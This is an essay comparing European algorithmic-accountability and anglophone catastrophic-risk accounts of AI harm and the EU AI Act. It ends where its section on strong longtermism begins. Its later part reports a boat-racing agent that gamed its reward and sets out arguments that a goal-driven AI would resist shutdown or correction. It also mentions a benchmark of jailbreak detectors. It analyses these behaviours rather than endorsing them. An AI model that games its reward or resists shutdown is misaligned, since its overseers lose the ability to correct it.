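# European algorithmic accountability and anglophone catastrophic risk: two accounts of AI harm and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

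## Two ways of describing what AI can do wrong

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Companies, governments and campaign groups tried to shape it. Two communities among the campaign groups brought different accounts of what AI can do wrong.

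German and other European civil society groups spoke mostly of discrimination, of decisions that nobody could explain, and of who should answer for them. In this accountability framing, AI harm is documented injury to identifiable people or groups, for which a named body must answer and offer redress. A mostly English-speaking community spoke of powerful systems that might help someone kill on a vast scale, or that people might lose control of. In this catastrophic risk framing, AI harm is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible damage, up to human extinction.

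### The main organisations

Three groups on the accountability side recur throughout the history of the Act:

- AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, investigates automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as credit scores or benefit checks. Its aims, as AlgorithmWatch's *Vision, Mission & Values* lists them, include exposing discrimination and campaigning for transparency and accountability.
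- European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of more than 50 NGOs, by the count in EDRi's *Our Network*. Its members worry that technology, especially where it relies on AI, can amplify "social, racial and environmental injustices", in the words of EDRi's *Who we are*.
- Access Now, a member of EDRi, works for the digital rights of people and communities at risk around the world, according to Access Now's *Join our fight for digital rights*.

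Four others work mainly on large-scale risks from advanced AI:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which dates from 2014, wants to steer technology "away from extreme large-scale risks", the phrase in the Future of Life Institute's *Our mission*.
- The Future Society, a non-profit with a presence in the United States and Europe, aims to "align AI through better governance", according to The Future Society's *Press Room*. Its profile on a non-profit jobs site, Idealist's *The Future Society*, includes catastrophic risks among the things it helps governments to navigate.
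- Pour Demain, a think tank with Swiss roots, makes recommendations to the EU on the responsible development of general-purpose AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell* explains in a profile of one of its policy leads.
- CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, opened in Paris in March 2024 to teach, research and advise on what its founders call AI's "potentially catastrophic risks".

### Why "continental" and "anglophone" are rough labels

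Half of that second list is European. CeSIA's staff teach at two of France's leading universities and contributed to drafting the EU's code for AI developers. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva was founded in 2021 to strengthen international bodies against global catastrophic risks, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Pour Demain is harder to classify because its interests extend beyond catastrophe. Weblaw's *David Marti*, a profile of its head of AI policy, lists a 2023 study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure.

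The accountability view also has strong American advocates. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of large technology companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after a public break with Google over research on the harms of language models. The philosophical paper *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* names her among the scholars who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. By its own account, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, joined EDRi in 2007. Access Now extends well beyond continental Europe, with staff in London, New York, Nairobi, Manila and Tunis as well as Berlin and Brussels.

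Funding and language also cross the geographical divide. CeSIA is a French organisation that works on catastrophic risk, but its founders announced it in English on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the anglophone community writes. They thank funders that include Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. An American organisation, meanwhile, belongs to Europe's main digital rights network. The labels are usable as shorthand for where most of each community's people and institutions were when the Act took shape, but they predict poorly what any given group believes.

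### What it means to frame a harm

In the study of communication, Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing a subject as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side.

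An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, illustrates how much the selection can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Given this description, 22 percent chose the certain option.

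Entman's scheme suggests three questions to ask of any account of AI harm: who is hurt, who is responsible, and what the remedy is. A fourth question, what counts as evidence, is not in Entman's scheme but belongs here because the two communities so often disagree about it.

| | Accountability framing | Catastrophic risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt? | Identifiable people and groups, such as job applicants whom a biased system rejects | Very large populations, perhaps all of humanity, including people not yet born |
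| What counts as evidence? | Documented cases, audits, investigative journalism, studies of systems in use | Tests of what models can do, trends in their abilities, expert forecasts, reasoning about events without precedent |
| Who is responsible? | The company that built the system and the company or authority that uses it | Chiefly the developers of the most advanced models, and governments that fail to coordinate |
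| What is the remedy? | Transparency, assessments of effects on rights, complaint and redress, sometimes a ban | Testing and safeguards before release, limits on development, new institutions, international agreements |

AlgorithmWatch's staff have set out the European accountability account at length. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) call for attention to "lived impacts" and to imbalances of power between corporations, governments and the communities that AI affects. Their evidence is local. For instance, AlgorithmWatch studied language models' safeguards against election misinformation in German regional and Swiss national elections, and found that they did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. Other investigations looked at the spread of data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI, and people's experiences of algorithmic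 discrimination. One remedy is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a structured study of how a system may affect people's rights. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for these assessments.

The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes a different set of victims: people alive today and "all the people who have yet to be born", with humanity possibly at "the brink of extinction". No one can document an extinction in advance, but the institute's principles state that many problems can be anticipated and that people must plan for them before they are fully manifest. The institute therefore wants policies, institutions and agreements in place early, including coordination between rivals.

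Loi and colleagues object that a survey asking AI scientists when human-level AI will arrive collects personal judgments about something unprecedented and, unlike repeated coin flips, does not measure a frequency. They think that using such numbers in a calculation gives policy a false precision. One reply is that a regulator who waits for a frequency will act only after the catastrophe has happened, perhaps several times. Both points are sound, but they don't settle how much weight a forecast deserves.

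The two accounts are less distinct in practice, since some people who worry about catastrophe also prefer to argue from failures that have already occurred. CeSIA's staff say they generally present AI risks through concrete failures and avoid theoretical arguments. Much as an auditor might test credit-scoring software, they built a benchmark to test software meant to detect attempts to trick a language model into ignoring its rules. Every safeguard they tested detected less than 34.2 percent of the attacks in at least one set.

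Each side also shares some of the other's concerns. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They object instead to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to choose how to do the most good. FLI complains that companies develop the most advanced AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner", and it opposes concentrations of power.

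### More than two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, examined the wider version of this divide, which people in the field usually call AI ethics versus AI safety. They treat the two camps as stereotypes used in public debate that fit few people well. Opinions also vary on whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, as critics of extinction talk, though the two would agree on little else about how to govern technology companies.

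Bristow and colleagues think even the usual names for the camps are misleading. They expect discrimination, the "near-term" harm, to be around for the foreseeable future, and they think a "long-term" harm like loss of control could do serious damage within a decade. They also find a good deal of common ground, since both camps distrust the companies' own commitment to responsibility, support regulation and are interested in impact assessments.

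However, they also identify a disagreement that greater civility would not resolve. People in the safety camp generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in the ethics camp think this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. The two wordings in the disease experiment described identical outcomes, whereas the two AI camps partly disagree about what will happen, which affects how urgent a problem looks and where money should go. The paper argues from existing writing, not a survey, so it shows that views combine in many ways but does not measure how many people hold each combination.

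### How the European Union makes a law

Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Its proposal goes to the European Parliament, which is elected by citizens, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both must approve the same text, which is why people in Brussels call them the co-legislators.

In the Parliament, one or more members act as rapporteurs, who draft the Parliament's changes and lead its negotiators. Other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the work. In the Council, one government holds the presidency for six months and looks for a compromise among the rest. A law like the AI Act needs the support of at least 15 governments that together represent 65 percent of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block it with one or two smaller allies.

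Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission behind closed doors in a trilogue. The Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament did so in June 2023. The trilogue ended in a deal in December 2023, under Spain's presidency of the Council, and the final votes followed in spring 2024. Campaigners and companies had different people to persuade at each stage: Commission officials first, then members of the Parliament and national ministries, and at the end a small group of negotiators.

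The Act is a regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state without the need for separate national laws. But it leaves much detail to later guidelines, technical standards and codes, and lobbying over those continued.

### The structure of the AI Act

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of practices that the Act bans. There are currently nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, was added by the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, and takes effect in December 2026.

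High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, as well as safety components in infrastructure and some products. The provider, which develops and markets a system, must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, also has duties, and certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are mainly subject to disclosure requirements, and the Act adds almost no requirements for the many remaining systems.

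The Commission's explanation of why Europe needs such rules closely resembles AlgorithmWatch's arguments. The Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in hiring or when applying for a public benefit.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products by other companies. Because such a model has no single use to classify it by, the duties fall on its provider, whatever customers later do with it. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities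 of the most advanced models. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes the Code as a bridge until European technical standards for these models exist.

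Several of the people who negotiated the Act read its rules on systemic risk as addressing both communities' concerns, rather than leaving the accountability community's concerns to the high-risk rules. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025), parliamentary negotiators and a representative of the Spanish presidency asked the responsible Commission vice-president for a Code that protects society against systemic risks to "health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy".

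## How German and European groups came to focus on accountability and discrimination, to 2021

AlgorithmWatch began as a project about journalism. Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist in Berlin, founded it at the end of 2015 with Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. Spielkamp had spent four years failing to raise money for workshops on how reporters could hold algorithms to account, as he told Odenthal in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?* (2018). *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a lecture in which Spielkamp credited part of the inspiration to Nick Diakopoulos, whose report for the Tow Center, a journalism institute in New York, had called for investigations into the power of algorithms. Newsrooms had little money for such work, so a charity could take it on.

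AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016 and referred readers to a short statement of principles. AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* consists of five theses and a definition. The theses are, in substance:

- Algorithmic decision-making is never neutral.
- Its creator is responsible for its results, and the designer is not the only creator.
- People must be able to understand it in order to control it democratically.
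- Democratic societies have a duty to make it understandable, through technology, regulation and oversight bodies.
- Societies have to decide how much of their freedom they let it pre-empt.

The definition covers much more than software. It starts with people designing a way to collect data, includes their rules for interpreting the analysis and turning the interpretation into a decision, and ends with an automatic action. In credit scoring, for example, somebody chooses which records count, somebody decides what a pattern in them means for the risk of default, and a bank decides which scores are too low for a loan. All of them may have to answer for a refusal. The founders expected "enormous promise" as well as "enormous dangers" from automation, and did not object to it as such.

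### Search results from volunteers' browsers

AlgorithmWatch's first big investigation tested whether Google's algorithms showed voters only what fit their existing views before the German federal election of September 2017. The activist Eli Pariser had warned of such "filter bubbles" in 2011, and the fear was widespread. Six German state media authorities commissioned the study.

*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) describes the method. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians, and sent the first page of results to a central server. People installed it 4,384 times. An early Firefox version gave every user the same identification number, so the researchers had to discard about a third of the links from Google's main search. They still had more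 than eight million records from over 1,500 people.

The researchers then compared the results of pairs of volunteers. Two people who searched for the same politician at the same time each received about nine links and shared between seven and eight on average. Results for parties varied more, with two to four links that differed, largely because Google showed people the websites of local party branches. Results for the Greens differed by about three links on average, but by only one after the researchers removed obviously local sites. This was the first large audit by a group that wanted to expose algorithmic harm, and in a later journal version, *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019) call the opportunity for filter bubbles in these data negligible.

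The volunteers were self-selected, many coming through the news site Spiegel Online, so they may not have resembled voters in general. Spielkamp also conceded, in the lecture that Bruns summarises, that people may not search for politics with such generic terms. The finding applies only to Google. Krafft and colleagues considered social media more vulnerable to filter bubbles, but outsiders had no adequate way to collect the data from Facebook.

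In 2021 AlgorithmWatch used a browser plug-in to study how Facebook ranked political posts. After Facebook threatened legal action, AlgorithmWatch ended the project and published an open letter, which more than 6,000 people signed. It had already been campaigning for laws that would give researchers access to platforms' data. The episode strengthened the case for those laws, because researchers could continue this kind of audit only while the company tolerated it.

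### OpenSCHUFA

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, holds records on nearly 70 million people, and a low score can prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat or a phone contract. Its scoring formula is a trade secret. OpenSCHUFA (2018), a crowdfunding appeal by AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, proposed to examine the formula from the outside. People would request a free copy of their own record, photograph it and upload it with details such as their age, sex and postcode, and software would turn the photographs into data.

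More than 1,800 supporters gave nearly 44,000 euros. By that November people had sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests and donated about 3,000 records, by the count of the Open Knowledge Foundation. Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. Between them, the partners reported several oddities:

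- Some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts.
- For almost a quarter of the people, SCHUFA had at most three data points.
- Businesses used different versions of the score, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10 percent.
- Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to affect the result, and young men often did worse.

The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that the scoring procedure was "broken", which goes somewhat further than the data support. A credit score is a prediction, so someone without debts can get a poor score, even if it is calculated correctly, when people with similar records have often defaulted. Whether a bank should refuse that person a loan is a separate question, and a fair one to ask in public.

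The sample was also small and skewed. SCHUFA put it at 0.0042 percent of the people in its files, according to *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores*, an article in the banking trade journal Kreditwesen whose first point was that nobody had worked out the formula. Spielkamp admitted to Odenthal that many donors were well-off people from the organisers' own circles who did not have a bad score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, unexpectedly led SCHUFA to give individuals much less data than before, and the project could not use records from after that date. The campaign still drew political attention, and Germany's consumer protection minister called on the company to be more transparent. SCHUFA now publishes the criteria for its newest score.

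Even the full formula would not have settled who makes the decision. SCHUFA calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, so each can say the other is responsible. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021) observed that banks treat a middling score as an unquestionable fact and usually refuse credit because of it.

The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, in a case about a person who was refused a loan after a poor SCHUFA rating. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The judges held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the restriction by leaving the final decision to the lender. The ruling gave some legal support to AlgorithmWatch's second thesis, that these systems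 have more than one responsible creator, although the court relied on data protection rules that predate the AI Act.

### The *Automating Society* reports

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, also tried to find out which systems were in use across Europe. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* covers 12 EU countries and contains more than 60 case studies. One describes a Finnish service that scanned job applicants' private emails to build personality profiles. The editors wanted European examples because American ones, such as software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, had dominated the discussion. They presented the results in the European Parliament in January 2019.

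The editors avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they found it vague and thought it suggested that machines have intentions. It could also exclude simple rule-based programs that have a major effect on people's lives. They preferred "automated decision-making", and they counted the choice to use a system as part of the system. For a fraud detector, they would ask both whether the data were biased and whether a government had bought the system because budget cuts had left too few case workers. This definition puts much more weight on who uses a system and why than on how capable the technology is, which is nearly the reverse of the catastrophic risk framing.

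*Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey to 16 countries, with more than 100 examples from over 40 researchers. It opens with British school-leavers who protested in London in August 2020. The pandemic had closed the schools, and the exam regulator had used software to estimate grades. In 40 percent of cases the result was lower than expected, according to reframe[Tech], the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project on algorithms. The government gave in and used the teachers' predictions instead.

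Chiusi and colleagues found too little transparency in all 16 countries. In Poland, disclosing how the state's system for spotting illegal bank transactions worked could bring up to five years in prison. Face recognition, almost absent from the first edition of the report, had spread to schools, stadiums and airports. They also found a few successes. A Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence had helped to protect many women, and an automated system in Portugal had reportedly cut prescription fraud by 80 percent in a year.

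The authors judge that most of the systems in use are more likely to endanger people than to benefit them. They also say that a real judgment would need more data, and a collection of cases that researchers found noteworthy cannot show what is true of most systems. Contributors to the first edition had about five days each and no time for freedom of information requests. The reports are better evidence for the more modest claim that such systems were common by 2020 and that outsiders could rarely check them.

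### Welfare scoring in the Netherlands and Austria

The cases that carried the most political weight involved benefits systems. The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to an Amnesty International investigation reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

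Removing citizenship from the model would not necessarily have solved the problem. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that seemingly neutral data, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, therefore demanded a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or such proxies in risk scoring for fraud and crime, and an effective remedy for the victims. Officials also contributed to the disaster by demanding large repayments over small mistakes, which made a false suspicion far more destructive.

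Campaigners defeated another Dutch system in court. SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked government records such as those on work, tax, housing and benefits, and generated reports on people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Officials did not separately inform the people concerned. Between 2008 and 2014 the authorities completed 21 projects with SyRI or its precursors, 19 of which targeted particular neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union confederation sued the state. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, told the court that SyRI threatened human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

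In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But it held that the state must strike a fair balance with privacy, and that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court struck down the legislation without requiring proof that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person.

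Austria's public employment service built a model that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate costly help such as training on the middle group. The model gave lower estimates to women, people over 50 and people with disabilities, because people in these categories had found work less often in the past. The service defended this as a realistic picture of the labour market. Critics replied that the service would be giving people less help because employers had discriminated against them. This objection differed from the one in the Dutch childcare affair, where the accusations were false, because it would hold even if every prediction were correct. The Austrian data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, and years of litigation followed.

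### A worked example

A hypothetical fraud score shows how a system that seems accurate overall can treat a minority badly, and what accountability would change. Suppose an authority applies the score to 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 belong to a minority. In both the minority and the majority, 2 percent are committing fraud. The score wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people in the minority and 3 percent of those in the majority.

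| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Honest people | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 3.7% |
| False alarms | 980 | 2,646 | 3,626 |

The minority makes up 10 percent of the population but receives 27 percent of the false alarms. Fraud is equally common everywhere, so differences in behaviour cannot explain the gap.

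Because fraudsters are rare, most people flagged at a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent would be innocent. Even if the score caught all 2,000 fraudsters, it would flag 5,626 people, and 64 percent of them would be innocent. Among flagged members of the minority, the figure would be 83 percent. Real systems can do worse. In Denmark, 90 percent of the cases officials opened because of one model were not fraud, according to an Amnesty report covered in Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). That model used nationality to look for recipients who had secretly moved abroad.

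An audit would reveal the difference between 10 and 3 percent. People who receive a letter from the fraud department cannot see this difference, and the authority may miss it if it looks only at the total. The auditor needs to know who belongs to the minority, so a ban on using such data in the score must still allow its use in tests. If the authority then lowered the minority's rate to 3 percent, it would spare 686 innocent people.

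However, an audit doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The law must also require the company that built the score, the authority that uses it, or both to correct it or switch it off. Otherwise, the authority can blame the software, and the company can blame how the authority used it.

Even the corrected score would flag 2,940 honest people. Only a right to contest the result would help them, and only if they learn about the score and get an explanation they can challenge. But complaints are a poor substitute for the audit. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the original score complained, the authority would receive 98 complaints from the minority and about 265 from everyone else, and might conclude that the minority had less cause for complaint.

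### Acting before there are victims

All of these arguments rely on cases, which take time to come to light. Chiusi and colleagues write that activism "is mostly a reactive endeavor", and by the time citizens organise, a system may already have violated their rights. AlgorithmWatch has sometimes presented this focus on cases as a strength. In *Promise and prejudice when algorithms decide*, a Green European Journal interview from before the GDPR took effect, the group's representative favoured "looking at actual harm being done" over treating all data processing as a risk to privacy.

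Relying on cases has another drawback. Secrecy hides the evidence that campaigners need, so the best-documented harms may not be the worst ones. People who know how to request their credit record are also more likely to appear in a study. An entirely new technology has no past cases to study.

The groups did sometimes act early. Activists in Berlin helped prevent the spread of face recognition after a trial at Südkreuz station, and academics, journalists and the data protection authority in Denmark got a system for profiling vulnerable families put on hold. Chiusi and colleagues called for safeguards before any trial. Such safeguards work well against harms that resemble earlier ones, because an assessor who has read about the Dutch parents knows to ask about nationality. They help much less with accidents of a kind that nobody has seen before.

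Another way to act early is to set duties according to how much harm a system could do. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that the federal government appointed in 2018, proposed this in October 2019. It defined five levels by the likelihood and severity of possible harm:

| Level | Potential for harm | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency and checks after the fact |
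| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also continuous oversight by the authorities |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The panel also wanted the EU to turn the idea into a general law on algorithmic systems. The European Commission described the scheme's five levels in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, but at that point it favoured a simpler division between high-risk uses and everything else. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had four levels of risk, was closer to the German model.

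Some German influence is therefore likely, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. The EU already had laws on product safety, and the proposal drew heavily on them. It also differed from the German panel's scheme, which envisaged official approval for many risky systems and constant supervision of the riskiest. The Commission let the providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance.

### The statement of 30 November 2021

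AlgorithmWatch had supported the principle of regulating by risk, in Germany and in the EU, but was unhappy with how the Commission applied it. Together with EDRi, Access Now and seven other organisations, it drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement to the Parliament and the national governments. The statement had 114 signatories when it came out on 30 November, and 123 according to a later AlgorithmWatch appeal, *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*. Most signatories were from continental Europe, though Britain's Big Brother Watch and an American organisation, Aspiration, also signed.

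The signatories objected that the Commission had placed most duties on providers, although much of the danger comes from how others use a system. The proposal also gave the people affected no rights of their own. Several of the statement's nine goals answer these complaints directly:

- **Assessment.** Anyone deploying a high-risk system should first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, naming the groups it is likely to affect.
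- **Transparency.** Deployers should register each use in a public EU database, and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them.
- **Redress.** People should have a right to an explanation and to an effective remedy, individually or as a group. Public interest organisations should be able to file complaints that trigger an investigation.
- **Prohibitions.** The EU should ban emotion recognition, predictive policing and remote biometric identification in public, as well as social scoring by companies as well as governments.
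- **Enforcement.** National authorities need enough staff. The Commission expected between one and 25 full-time posts in each country, which the signatories thought clearly insufficient.

They also asked for rules on accessibility and energy use, and wanted elected lawmakers, not industry-dominated standards bodies, to decide political matters such as how to reduce bias. In the follow-up letter to the Council, AlgorithmWatch and ten other groups defended a broad definition of AI. They described SyRI as little more than a spreadsheet and a script, and feared that a law aimed at systems with "autonomy" would not cover it.

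The signatories called the proposal's approach to risk "dysfunctional" because it sorted systems into fixed levels in advance, while risk depends partly on context. They wanted regulators to be able to add new bans and new high-risk areas as technology developed. But the systems they listed all had a particular purpose, such as predicting crime or assessing migrants. None of the nine goals dealt with general-purpose models, for which AlgorithmWatch set out demands in 2023.

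## How anglophone communities came to focus on catastrophe, to 2021

While AlgorithmWatch was studying credit scores, a few philosophers and computer scientists, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and California, were worrying about machines that did not exist yet. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. By 2021 the worry had become an argument with four steps:

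1. Developers will build AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. Such a system may pursue a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. Its makers may notice too late to correct it.
4. The resulting loss could be permanent.

Disagreements about the steps compound. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all the steps being true at about 6 percent, while someone who gives each step 10 percent should put it at one in 10,000.

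### How a capable system could go wrong

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought the discussion was premature, and in 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AI's progress since then has weakened this objection more than it has weakened any of the objections below.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis answers another common reaction, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to do something monstrous. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could have superhuman skill of this kind and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom borrows an example from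 the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Some philosophers may dispute the thesis because they think that anyone who fully understands morality will want to act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine could plan well without that kind of understanding.

The thesis concerns only what is possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to think that developers might produce a bad goal by accident. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. If the objective leaves out some of the things that matter, the machine will often push those to extreme values (Russell 2014, *Of myths and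 moonshine*). For example, a system told only to cut a building's heating bill might seal every vent to save fuel, which would make the air worse. Something similar happened in 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

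Engineers normally deal with such faults by switching the machine off and fixing it. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis, that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, explains why this might fail. A system that is trying to achieve something next year has a reason to be running next year, even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) make this point with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The system also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goal if they did.

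Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador disputed this in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that evolution gave people drives to survive and dominate, and that nobody has to build such drives into a machine. This doesn't fully answer Bostrom's argument, which requires only a goal that extends into the future and enough skill to plan for it. But it is an open question how many AI systems have such goals, and staying on would do little to help a program that answers one question and stops.

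Russell thinks better design could avoid the problem. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and therefore a reason to let the person switch it off.

People also disagree about how much warning there would be. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes the classic fear that a human-level system will design better and better versions of itself, quickly surpass people and take over. People who expect gradual progress also expect smaller failures first, and chances to learn from them.

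Extinction is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers, think a powerful AI could also rule for as long as civilisation lasts, since it could copy itself, would not age and could monitor everyone. No human regime has had these advantages, which weakens the objection that human regimes have always fallen eventually.

### Putting numbers on a catastrophe

Many of these writers belonged to effective altruism or were close to it, and they compared problems by expected value. The expected number of deaths from a catastrophe is the number of people it would kill multiplied by the probability that it happens. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Even though there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies, a policy that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would count as saving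 8 million lives.

If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000. A government that could prevent 100,000 deaths from air pollution with the same money should do that instead. But if a trillion future people would also lose their chance to live, the expected loss is about a million lives, and preventing the catastrophe is the better use of the money. Counting future people makes the most difference when the risk is small. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent has enough reason to act for the sake of people alive today.

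Parfit made the point about future people by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. If only the living count, the first war is worse than peace by about 7.9 billion deaths, and the second is worse than the first by another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second would also end all the history still to come. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom concludes that people acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

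### Strong longtermism

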